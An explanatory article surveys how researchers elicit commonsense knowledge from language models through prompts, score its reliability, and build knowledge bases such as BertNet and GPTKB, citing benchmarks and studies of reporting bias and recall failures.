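# Extracting commonsense knowledge from language models: prompting, confidence scores and feeding the knowledge back

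## What commonsense knowledge is and how a language model holds it

Commonsense knowledge consists of facts about everyday objects, events and people that most adults know but seldom state: lemons are sour, people buy groceries in order to cook, a dropped glass may break. Computer scientists have been writing down such facts for machines for decades, because a program that lacks them misreads ordinary requests. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn many of these facts from the text they train on. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to extract the facts as explicit statements, score each statement's reliability, and feed the good ones back to a model to improve its reasoning.

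Commonsense knowledge has no universally accepted definition. *Large-Scale Acquisition of Refined Commonsense Knowledge* (Nguyen, 2024) defines it mainly by contrast with encyclopaedic knowledge, which concerns named entities, such as the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Commonsense knowledge concerns kinds of things and activities, such as the fact that bicycles have two wheels. It also excludes expert knowledge, so it includes the fact that elephants have trunks but not the fact that a trunk contains 40,000 muscles.

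The difference between factual and commonsense knowledge matters most when somebody has to check a statement. A claim about Berlin is true or false for everyone, and a reference work will settle it. A commonsense statement may hold only in some places or for some members of a group. Tipping the waiter is right in the United States but can be rude in Japan, and "elephants drink milk" is true only of calves. Much of the recent evidence on how well models recall facts and signal doubt comes from names, dates and places, so it can be applied to common sense only with some caution.

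### Triples, if-then relations and generics

A triple records a fact in three slots, called head, relation and tail, as in (oven, used for, baking). Programs can search and link triples easily, and a knowledge base, a store of facts that people can search and check, is usually a collection of them. But triples lose detail. Nguyen gives the example of a bus. "Carries passengers" and "is used for transporting people" mean much the same, but a program that compares strings treats them as two unrelated facts. "Drops visitors at the zoo on the weekend" puts a place and a time into a single tail.

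If-then relations about events use the same three slots. For example, if one person compliments another, the other will probably feel happy. Here the relation marks the tail, feeling happy, as a reaction. Other relations mark the tail as an intention, a precondition or an effect.

Much common sense is best expressed as a generic, a sentence that describes a kind of thing but allows exceptions. For example, people accept "birds can fly" even though penguins can't. Neither of the standard logical readings captures what they mean, since "all birds can fly" is false and "some birds can fly" is too weak to be of much use. Generics are therefore hard to label as simply true or false, so some evaluations instead ask human judges how typical a statement is. A generic is one type of knowledge statement, which is any fact written as an ordinary sentence.

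### From hand-coding to language models

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 by paying experts to enter common sense by hand in a formal logical language. The language let them attach assumptions to groups of facts, a feature most later projects gave up. The work was slow. Nguyen reports an average of 25 assertions per expert per hour and a total of more than 25 million, though the total includes specialist knowledge and outsiders can't tell how much of it is common sense. Cyc was also hard for outsiders to use, because its syntax was difficult to learn and the free version, OpenCyc, had its last release in 2012.

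Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead asked the public to contribute. More than 14,000 volunteers typed in over a million English sentences, which were merged into just over 100,000 distinct assertions. The project was far cheaper than Cyc, but its sentences were more loosely worded and contained more errors. ConceptNet, first released in 2004, converted the sentences into triples and later added material from dictionaries and other databases. Its English part now has more than 1.6 million commonsense assertions. ConceptNet still has few facts about many concepts, and it ranks facts poorly because the ranking depends on how many contributors entered each one. For example, it gives tree, garden and the Bible similar scores as places to find a snake.

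Volunteers had written little about what people want and how they react. ATOMIC (2019) addressed this by paying crowd workers to write the likely causes and effects of some 24,000 events, which produced 877,000 if-then assertions. Each assertion required human labour, and the original collection contained little about physical objects.

Mining web text offered a way to collect commonsense knowledge on a large scale without paying people to write it down. Quasimodo, for example, collected the questions that search engines suggest, since anyone who asks why cats purr assumes that they do. It gathered 6.2 million assertions this way, including poor ones such as (elephant, be, the best). Text mining could supply many assertions, but it could not reliably supply clean facts or facts too obvious for anyone to write down.

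Researchers turned to language models in 2019. The LAMA test showed that a model could complete some ConceptNet facts with no further training, and COMET, a model with extra training on ConceptNet and ATOMIC, generated new triples on request. A language model can produce an answer for nearly any concept, which no earlier source could do. However, a generated triple cannot be traced to a source document, and a false one reads as smoothly as a true one.

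### How a language model stores a fact

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens of thousands. Given a text with a gap, it computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w | text) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. The scores depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. In training, a program repeatedly hides a token in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the hidden token, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over an enormous amount of text, "sour" fills the gap in "lemons taste ___" often enough that training makes it a probable word there, without anyone entering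 the fact that lemons are sour.

Left-to-right models, such as the GPT family, always have the gap at the end. They write by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. They also give a probability to a whole sentence, by multiplication:

P(lemons are sour) = P(lemons) × P(are | lemons) × P(sour | lemons are)

Fill-in-the-blank models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, can fill a gap anywhere in a text using the words on both sides of it. This works well for a triple with a one-word tail but badly for free writing, because somebody has to decide in advance how many blanks to leave. Much of the early evidence on common sense comes from these models, while modern chatbots write from left to right.

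The commonsense knowledge a language model produces depends heavily on its training text. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) gave BERT the word "Bears" followed by a blank. The top completion was "Club", and most of the rest were fragments of words. After further training on 496 books for children aged one to six, the top completions were "bite", "eat", "walk" and "sing".

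Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from contextual memory, which comes from the text in front of the model, and external memory, which comes from documents that a system fetches. The weights don't store knowledge as a list of sentences that researchers can read, so they usually rely on elicitation, which means getting the model to state what the weights hold. Sometimes the model fails to state a fact under one wording but produces it under another, which is called a recall failure.

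A model can also have a fact available and not use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants to get a car washed 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The researchers built 1,145 requests of this type, each with an obstacle that common sense reveals and numbers that distract from it. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. GLM-5.1 pointed out the obstacle but went along with the request anyway on 44.0% of the items.

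When the researchers dropped the task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it. However, the benchmark kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so its percentages do not estimate how often such failures happen in daily use. The follow-up questions also concerned answers that had already mentioned the obstacle, so they do not show how much of this knowledge the models had available when they never mentioned the obstacle.

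### Reporting bias

A model's probabilities describe text, which is a skewed record of the world. Text tends to mention the unusual more often than the obvious, a tendency called reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) demonstrated this with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, while "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

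They trace the distortion to two habits of speakers, who leave out what the listener already knows and prefer to mention what is interesting. The philosopher Paul Grice described the first habit as a maxim of saying as much as necessary and no more. Text still conveys obvious facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. A system that generalises over enough of these examples might learn facts that are rarely stated.

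Early language models managed this only in part. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared how often actions such as breathing, eating and dying happen in a lifetime with the scores they got from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models gave some probability even to actions that were missing from the raw word counts, but overall their scores were further from the real frequencies than the counts were. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, where zero is a perfect match, the counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. Much of the error came from rare, dramatic events such as dying, which the models overestimated even more than the text did.

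Larger models did much better, at least on colour. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa likewise ranked green first as the colour of most bananas. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on 521 objects by comparing the probabilities they gave to 11 colour words. Choosing the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in books gave the right answer 36.3% of the time, and RoBERTa reached 37.6%. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, reached 64.9% after seeing five worked examples. On objects with a single typical colour, which text is least likely to mention, PaLM reached 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the book counts.

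This is good evidence that scale can overcome the simplest kind of reporting bias, the kind found in adjacent words, but it does not establish how. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may just remember longer passages that mention the usual colour, or may have learned that "most" tends to go with typical colours.

Scale has helped less with types of information that people usually leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that match images with captions, so their result applies to text-only common sense by analogy. People rarely mention in a caption which object is to the left of another. Across five sizes of the openly trained model CLIP, accuracy on spatial relations stayed between 26.0% and 30.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Some commercial models scored above 90%, but their makers do not disclose the training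 data, so size may not be the reason. The researchers also had people caption 100 images. Under ordinary instructions, two captions contained a genuine negation, such as a remark on what was absent, and 52 did when the instructions asked for one. People will state what they normally leave out if asked, and researchers who prompt a model for commonsense knowledge hope that something similar works there.

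Reporting bias also affects which errors to expect. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that impossible events rarely appear in text, so models rightly give them low probability. Unlikely events appear often, and models have more trouble telling them from likely ones. If so, extracted common sense should contain less nonsense than overstatement, where things that do happen are presented as things that usually happen.

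### The question sets

Researchers usually judge extracted knowledge by whether it helps a model answer questions, and they often use the same six question sets. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 multiple-choice questions, each with five candidate answers. Crowd workers wrote the questions from ConceptNet triples, which gives ConceptNet facts an advantage on this set. *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) contains 14,343 yes/no questions collected through a game that rewarded players for misleading an AI. People score 94.1% on it.

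*PIQA* (2019) tests physical common sense by giving a practical goal and two ways to reach it, one of them right. WinoGrande uses pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing one word changes the answer. For example, in "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions that require a given science fact plus some everyday knowledge. QASC has school science questions with eight options that require combining two facts. Improvements on OpenBookQA or QASC therefore partly reflect better science knowledge.

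### One statement from start to finish

In the car wash example, a researcher first elicits knowledge by asking a model what someone should know about getting a car washed. Suppose the model writes three statements: "The car has to be at the car wash", "Car washes use water" and "Most people wash their car every day". Each statement then gets a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the statement is to be right. If the scores are 0.93, 0.97 and 0.30, a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 removes the claim about daily washing.

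The researcher then gives the two remaining statements back to the model, either in the prompt above the original question or as material for further training. This step is called reintegration. Human judges read the extracted statements, and the share they call true is the acceptance rate. The researcher also compares the model's new answers with direct answering, where the model responds without writing out any knowledge first. A statement can pass the first check without improving the model's answer. For example, "Car washes use water" is true and has the highest score of the three, but it gives the model no reason to change its answer from walking to driving.

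## Prompting a model for a single commonsense fact

To elicit a fact, a researcher gives the model a prompt, which is text to complete or answer. The same fact can be put into a prompt in many ways, and the choice affects whether the model produces the fact. The table shows the triple (oven, used for, baking) in seven forms. The wordings are illustrative, except for the odd words in the machine-optimised prompt, which come from a real prompt for judging film reviews.

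| Way of asking | What the model receives | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank sentence | An oven is used for ___. | A sentence pattern for the relation |
| Mined sentence | An oven for ___ | Known pairs and a large text collection |
| Paraphrase | People use an oven for ___. | One pattern and a translation program |
| Machine-optimised prompt | oven atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___ | Known triples and the model's weights |
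| Worked examples | A knife is used for cutting. A broom is used for sweeping. An oven is used for ___. | A few known triples |
| Plain instruction | What do people use an oven for? | A model trained to follow instructions |
| Model trained on triples | oven, UsedFor | Thousands of known triples |

### Fill-in-the-blank sentences

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built the LAMA (Language Model Analysis) test from existing collections of facts. For common sense, they used 11,458 ConceptNet facts whose tail is a single word. For each fact, they found a sentence that a volunteer had typed to express it, blanked out the tail, and had the model rank about 21,000 words for the gap. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first.

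BERT-large, the bigger of two BERT models, did this for 19.2% of the ConceptNet facts. Always giving the most common tail for each relation would have scored 4.8%. On encyclopaedic facts from Wikidata, a public database, BERT-large scored 32.3% and the same guessing strategy scored 22.0%. The model therefore beat guessing by a larger margin on commonsense facts, even though its score on them was lower.

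The 19.2% is also too low, because the answer key lacks many sensible answers. For "Birds have ___", BERT-large's first choice was "wings", while the key had "feathers". For "Typing requires ___", it chose "patience", while the key had "speed". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises LAMA on these grounds, since birds also have legs and eyes. A question about where Dante was born doesn't have this problem because it has one correct answer.

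Checking more than the top answer helps somewhat. *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2022) found the expected answer in first place 24% of the time and in the top ten 59% of the time. The test covered frequent concepts and mixed ConceptNet facts with dictionary relations such as opposites. Loureiro and Jorge also gave BERT a separate token for each of about 117,000 word senses, because an ordinary blank holds only one token and many words are ambiguous. For "A mouse is made of ___", plain BERT offered wood, clay and bone. When the token for the computer device replaced "mouse", the top two answers were a plastic and glass.

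### Searching for a better wording

Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound on how many of the facts the model holds, because another wording of the prompt might retrieve facts that theirs missed. They compared this to searching a database for "is-working-for" when it stores the relation as "works-for". The search finds nothing, even though the fact is there.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the bound on 41 Wikidata relations. They mined some prompts from Wikipedia by finding sentences that contain both halves of a known pair and keeping the words that link them. They made others by translating a prompt into German and back. They then combined the prompts for each relation, giving every candidate answer y a score:

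score(y) = Σ_i w_i × log P(y | head, prompt i)

The weights w_i are higher for the prompts that worked best on a separate set of known facts. Because of the logarithm, an answer's score drops sharply if any heavily weighted prompt gives it a very low probability. The smaller BERT model scored 31.1% with hand-written prompts, 34.1% with the best method that used one prompt per relation, and 39.6% with the best combination of prompts.

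Some small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about players' positions raised accuracy by 23.2 points. "Is a type of" beat "is a subclass of" by 22.7 points, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its more common wording.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up on readable prompts altogether. Their program starts with the head, a few placeholder tokens and the blank. For each placeholder, it estimates how much every token w in the vocabulary would help:

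gain(w) ≈ e_w · ∇ log P(right answer | prompt)

Here e_w is the list of numbers that represents token w inside the model. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which changing the placeholder's numbers would most increase the log-probability of the right answer. The program tries the most promising tokens on known facts, keeps the best and repeats the process. It uses the final tokens for every fact with the same relation. On LAMA's Wikidata facts this reached 43.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt.

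### Worked examples, instructions and further training

A few completed examples before the blank show the model which relation the researcher means and what form the answer should take. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) used this method with sentence patterns and no description of the task. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that the method significantly raised LAMA scores.

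Modern chatbots also accept plain instructions. They can answer in full sentences, which can include the exceptions and conditions that a one-word blank leaves out. But a program can no longer check the answer by comparing it with one expected word, so a person or another model has to judge it.

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, instead trained an early GPT model on known triples. The model receives a head and a relation, such as "take a nap" and Causes, and learns to write the tail, "have energy". After training, it can complete triples about events it has not seen. Human judges accepted 77.5% of its top answers about ATOMIC events, fairly close to the 86.2% they accepted of the tails that people had written for ATOMIC. When the judges rated ten answers per question instead of one, the model's rate on ATOMIC fell to 56.5%. For ConceptNet relations, they accepted 91.7%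 of its top answers.

These rates don't show how much commonsense knowledge the GPT model contained before it was trained on ATOMIC. To test this, Bosselut and colleagues trained an identical model on the ATOMIC triples alone, with no earlier training on ordinary text. Judges accepted 49.5% of its answers in the ten-answer test, only seven points below COMET's rate. Much of what COMET produces could therefore come from patterns in the triples. This hardly matters for generating many plausible triples, but it makes COMET a poor measure of parametric memory.

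### Telling recall from guesswork

A model's score is a lower bound on what it knows only if its right answers come from its own knowledge. Tuning the prompt makes that less certain, because tuning uses the right answers for other facts with the same relation and can build patterns from them into the prompt. The subtitle of *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), "Learning vs. Learning to Recall", refers to this distinction between learning answers during tuning and recalling what the model already knew.

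For example, one prompt that Jiang and colleagues mined for the religion relation is "___ tirthankara [name]". A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the prompt points to Jainism whoever the person is. A commonsense equivalent would be "People put dough in an oven for ___". A model could fill in "baking" from the word "dough" without having learned anything about ovens.

Researchers can detect such guesses in several ways, most simply by calculating what a constant answer would score. In the native-language relation, for instance, more than half of the right answers are French. Jiang and colleagues also averaged accuracy over distinct answers, so that French counted no more than any other language. Under this measure, the score for constant guessing fell from 22.0% to 2.2%. The gain from combining prompts on the smaller BERT model shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8, which suggests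 that part of the original gain came from favouring common answers.

LAMA-UHN, a harder version of LAMA, also leaves out facts that a model can guess from a name. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) explains that one filter removes a fact if the answer appears inside the name, as with the Apple Watch and its maker. Another removes facts that a model can infer from the name alone, such as a person's probable native language. Jiang and colleagues' scores fell sharply on this version, but their combined prompts still beat the hand-written ones by a wide margin, so better wording had improved recall as well as guessing.

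A third test changes the question in a way that should change the answer, or adds something that should make no difference. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted negations into LAMA sentences, including some based on ConceptNet facts, and put misleading words in front of them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), reports that BERT's accuracy dropped steeply with such changes, though further training made models much more robust. If a model completes "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word, its answer probably depends only on the word "birds".

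### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Experiments with better prompts showed that models know some of the facts they get wrong, but didn't show how many. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured that number in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model had to finish the sentence or, in another version, answer a question at the end of the text. A stored fact should be easiest to produce in this setting because it resembles the model's training text. To check whether the model could recall the fact, they removed the article and asked two differently worded questions about where Oasis first played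 and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

The model answered each question eight times. With c correct and i incorrect answers, its grade was

g = c / (c + i)

and it passed if g was above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model passed at least one of the two tests with the article, and as known if it passed all four questions without it. A stored fact that the model did not know was a recall failure. They also repeated the four questions with thinking switched on, which means that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They kept thinking off in the storage tests so that a model could not pass by working the answer out.

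The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly and 11–12% even with thinking. Size mainly helped with storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut the share of facts that a model had not stored from 85% to 23%, but recall failures became more common.

The definitions explain some of the gap between storage and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as storing a fact, but must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. If it had a 95% chance of passing each question independently, it would pass all four only 81% of the time. But the same rules applied to every stored fact, so they can't explain why some were so much harder to recall than others. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those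 from rarely visited ones. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on questions in the article's direction and 74% on reversed ones. Reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the thinking-optimised models had stored but not recalled directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Because these simple facts required little reasoning, this suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

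Rephrasing the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, whereas with BERT, a single preposition could change the score on a relation by 23 points. But all of the rephrased questions were clear and well formed, so the result does not show that careless prompts are now harmless.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, traced many recall failures to the start of the answer. In an experiment reported in October 2026, they gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers of at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy.

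Sok and colleagues tested on four models whether the correct first token works only as a hint, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and tried each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's, which was wrong for it. They chose pairs of tokens to which the model had assigned similar probabilities, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's likely candidates. If the token worked only as a hint, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. It was more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

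The models often recognised the right start, though far from always, but they rarely found it on their own. The experimenter has to know the answer already, so the method can diagnose recall failures but cannot extract new facts.

### Right answers that a strict key rejects

Some apparent failures come from how answers are marked. If the answer key says the Washington Square Arch is made of "Tuckahoe marble", exact matching marks "marble" wrong. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by restricting models to a list of standard names. At each step, the model may choose only a token that continues a name on the list.

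The scores are F1, which combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers that the model gives. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 32.3 without a list of allowed answers to 46.0 with a short one. But the short list contained only things that the database records as answers for that relation, so it excluded many wrong answers as well as variant names. With a list of all 3.6 million eligible entities, the model scored 35.8, so most of its gain came from having fewer options. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained mainly from the exclusion of variant names, going from 20.8 without a list to 29.1 with the full list and 33.0 with the short one. Strict matching does understate what the models know, but by less than the rise from 32.3 to 46.0 suggests.

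### What is known for common sense

All three of these recent studies used encyclopaedic facts, so their percentages do not apply to common sense. Their methods would also need changes. The four-question test depends on there being one right answer in each direction, but "What is an oven used for?" and "What do people use for baking?" both have several. It would also be hard to choose a first token or a list of standard names when "wings", "feathers" and "two legs" are all correct.

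A method can also help with encyclopaedic facts but harm commonsense ones. *Entities as Experts* (2020) describes training that focuses on names. This training improved results on two of LAMA's encyclopaedic sets but made results much worse on ConceptNet, where the answers are words such as "fly", "cry" and "happy".

The most detailed evidence on using plain instructions to extract commonsense knowledge comes from an early version of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) took about 20 questions from each of 11 commonsense datasets. They asked the model what knowledge each question required, then asked it to describe that knowledge. For a question about making an outdoor pillow, for example, they asked the model whether it understood what an outdoor pillow is. Human judges rated 82.66% of the descriptions correct on average, but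 only 54.92% for questions about social situations. About a quarter of the descriptions contained irrelevant or misleading material.

ChatGPT was worse at identifying which knowledge mattered. It named 84% of the knowledge that the judges considered necessary, but only 56% of what it named was necessary. It tended to answer better on the sets where it identified the relevant knowledge better, with a correlation of 0.77. The accuracy of its descriptions had a correlation of 0.40 with how well it answered, which is too weak to rule out chance with 11 sets.

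These samples are small and the model is old, so the percentages are out of date. But the 2026 car wash test showed that newer models can still fail to use a fact they can state. A prompt that names the object and the relation will therefore tend to elicit more knowledge than one that leaves the model to infer what is relevant.

### Choosing and checking a prompt

A sensible starting point with a current chatbot is a plain instruction that names the object and the relation and allows several answers. Worked examples help to fix the format, but they should differ enough that the model doesn't just copy their type of answer. Letting the model think before answering takes more computation, and the evidence that it helps recall comes from encyclopaedic facts, so it's worth testing on a sample of everyday facts before using it on thousands. The same sample can show whether to use several wordings,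 which systems such as BertNet combine automatically.

Machine-optimised prompts need known triples and access to the model's weights, and their gains were reported on BERT-era models. Training on triples makes more sense when a project needs output in a fixed format and already has thousands of examples. If every prompt fails, the model may still hold the fact. Researchers can look for it by using the model's internal activity to score candidate answers, or they can use reinforcement learning to improve recall.

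Some bad prompts are easy to spot from their answers. When Jiang and colleagues gave BERT "___ released the DirectX", the top three completions were "Microsoft", "They" and "It", which shows that a pronoun fits the blank as well as a company name does. Other faults appear only when the researcher changes the input. If "oven", "lamp" and an invented word all produce "baking", the answer is coming from the rest of the prompt. If adding "not" leaves the answer unchanged, the model is probably matching words. If a different preposition changes many answers, the score depends too much on wording to estimate what the model knows.

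## Building a whole knowledge base from a model's answers

A question such as "What is an oven used for?" supplies the head ("oven") and the relation ("used for"), so the model only has to find the tail. To build a knowledge base, a program has to find both the head and the tail. If it is collecting facts of the form "A prevents B", it has to come up with "insurance" as well as "bankruptcy". RoBERTa's vocabulary contains 50,265 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion possible pairs even if every head and tail is a single token, and many useful heads and tails, such as "study hard", are longer.

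The output also has to be varied, free of duplicates and finite. Models tend to produce repetitive output. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifying Diversity and Quality in Commonsense Knowledge Graph Completion*, attribute this to the usual text-generation methods, which keep only the most probable continuations and so produce very similar tails. Duplicates also arise when one thing has several names, such as "Elbe" and "River Elbe". And if every answer leads to a new question, the process may never end.

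BertNet starts with a relation and searches for pairs that fit it, while GPTKB starts with one subject, asks the model for facts about it, and then asks about the things those facts mention.

### BertNet: searching for pairs that fit a relation

In *BertNet*, Hao, Tan and colleagues (2022) extracted triples from fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT and RoBERTa. For each relation, they supplied one prompt and five example pairs. For "prevent", the prompt was "A prevents B" and the pairs included (exercise, disease), (mask, virus) and (insurance, bankruptcy).

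The program first collects other wordings of the prompt. It puts an example pair into it, has GPT-3 paraphrase the sentence, and takes the pair out again. It repeats this until it has at least ten clearly different prompts. Some suit any pair, such as "A provides a safety net against B". Others keep details of the example pair. One made from masks and viruses mentions trapping the droplets from coughs and sneezes, which makes no sense for insurance.

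The program therefore gives each prompt a weight, based on how well it fits the example pairs. The fit, or compatibility, between a prompt p and a pair with head h and tail t is

f(h, t, p) = ⅔ × log P(h, t | p) + ⅓ × min{log P(h | p), log P(t | p, h)}

The first part is the log-probability of the whole pair. The second is the log-probability of its less likely half, which lowers the score of pairs where a very common word makes up for a poor partner. Suppose a model gives the head and tail of one pair probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1, and those of another 0.5 and 0.02. Both pairs have a joint probability of 0.01, but the first scores −3.8 and the second −4.4 because the second pair's less likely half has a lower probability.

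For each prompt, the program averages f over the five example pairs. It turns these averages, f̄, into weights with the same formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities:

w_p = exp(f̄_p) / Σ_q exp(f̄_q)

The consistency score of a new pair is its weighted average over all the prompts:

consistency(h, t) = Σ_p w_p × f(h, t, p)

Calculating this for billions of pairs would take too long, so the search starts with only the "weaker half" part of f. A pair can't score higher on that part than its head does alone, so the program can drop a low-scoring head without trying any tails. It also tries different numbers of blanks to allow for longer phrases. The program then re-ranks the search's 1,000 candidates by the full consistency score and keeps the top 100. For variety, no head or tail may appear more than five times.

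### How many of BertNet's triples people accepted

Hao and colleagues tested the method on 14 relations that existing knowledge bases hardly cover. Most concern everyday life, though a few involve companies or countries. Three people judged each triple, which was accepted if at least two called it true. The table shows RoBERTa-large's average acceptance rate and its rates for four of the relations.

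| Relation | AutoPrompt | Hand-written prompt | Highest-weighted prompt | All prompts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 33% | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| A can do B at C | 14% | 56% | 79% | 97% |
| A is the place for B | 41% | 76% | 63% | 89% |
| A prevents B | 18% | 42% | 60% | 40% |
| A can do B but is not good at it | 29% | 52% | 61% | 44% |

AutoPrompt did badly because it had only five known triples to learn from. Paraphrasing clearly helped on average, but on five of the 14 relations, combining the prompts did worse than using the single best one. For "prevents", bad prompts like the droplet one may be part of the reason, since a low weight reduces their influence without removing it.

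The judges often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 13-point gap between the hand-written prompt and the combined prompts is therefore better evidence than the 4-point gap between one good prompt and many.

These rates also apply only to the top-ranked triples. In another experiment by Hao and colleagues, with 12 relations, accuracy fell from 81.8% for 2,200 triples to 58.6% for 23,600. With ConceptNet's relations, it fell from 88.0% for 6,700 triples to 55.0% for 230,000. COMET, which had been trained on ConceptNet, reached 92.0% and 66.6% at the same two sizes when given the heads of BertNet's triples to complete.

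An accuracy figure for this type of extraction therefore means little without the size of the collection. Yu and colleagues, for instance, list BertNet at 55% and their own method at 85%, but this does not show which method is better, because 55% is the figure for BertNet's largest collection and Yu and colleagues scored their own output automatically. Their method gives a GPT-2 model extra training on ConceptNet, penalises repetition and removes low-probability tails.

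### GPTKB: following each answer to a new subject

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built the first GPTKB from GPT-4o-mini. They started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 imagined a system of linked documents. The model generated triples about Bush, including one with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as its tail. The program then prompted the model for facts about every name in the tails, and repeated this with the names in each new set of answers. It reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. The starting point hardly matters, because well-known people and places are so closely connected.

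Without guidance on how many facts to return, the model gave similar numbers for famous and obscure subjects. The prompt therefore includes targets of 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, with an instruction to return an empty list for unfamiliar subjects. A separate prompt is used to identify which tails are named entities, such as people, organisations and works of art, and only these become new subjects. In early attempts without a good filter, the extraction drifted into translations and facts about words.

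Hu and colleagues stopped the run ten steps from Bush. By then the program had asked about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them. The next stage, consolidation, tidied up the wording. The model had used 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" for the same relation. The program compared the names by meaning, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1, and merged each name into the most similar of the more common ones if the similarity was above

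threshold = 1.4 × log n / log n_max, kept between 0.75 and 0.95

Here n is how often the name occurs and n_max is the count for the most common name. Rare names have a lower threshold, so they merge more easily. This left 567,000 relations. The program also merged two people if they had the same birth date, very similar names and enough triples in common.

### Size, cost and accuracy

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. For version 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) changed the procedure to handle duplicates and shared names during extraction. The accuracy figures below are based on about 1,000 sampled triples, which language models checked against web pages.

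| Version | Source model | Triples | Entities | Cost | Time | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 31% |
| v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 75.5% |
| 2.0 (August 2026) | GPT-5.1, with GPT-5-mini for sorting | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days | 92.8% |

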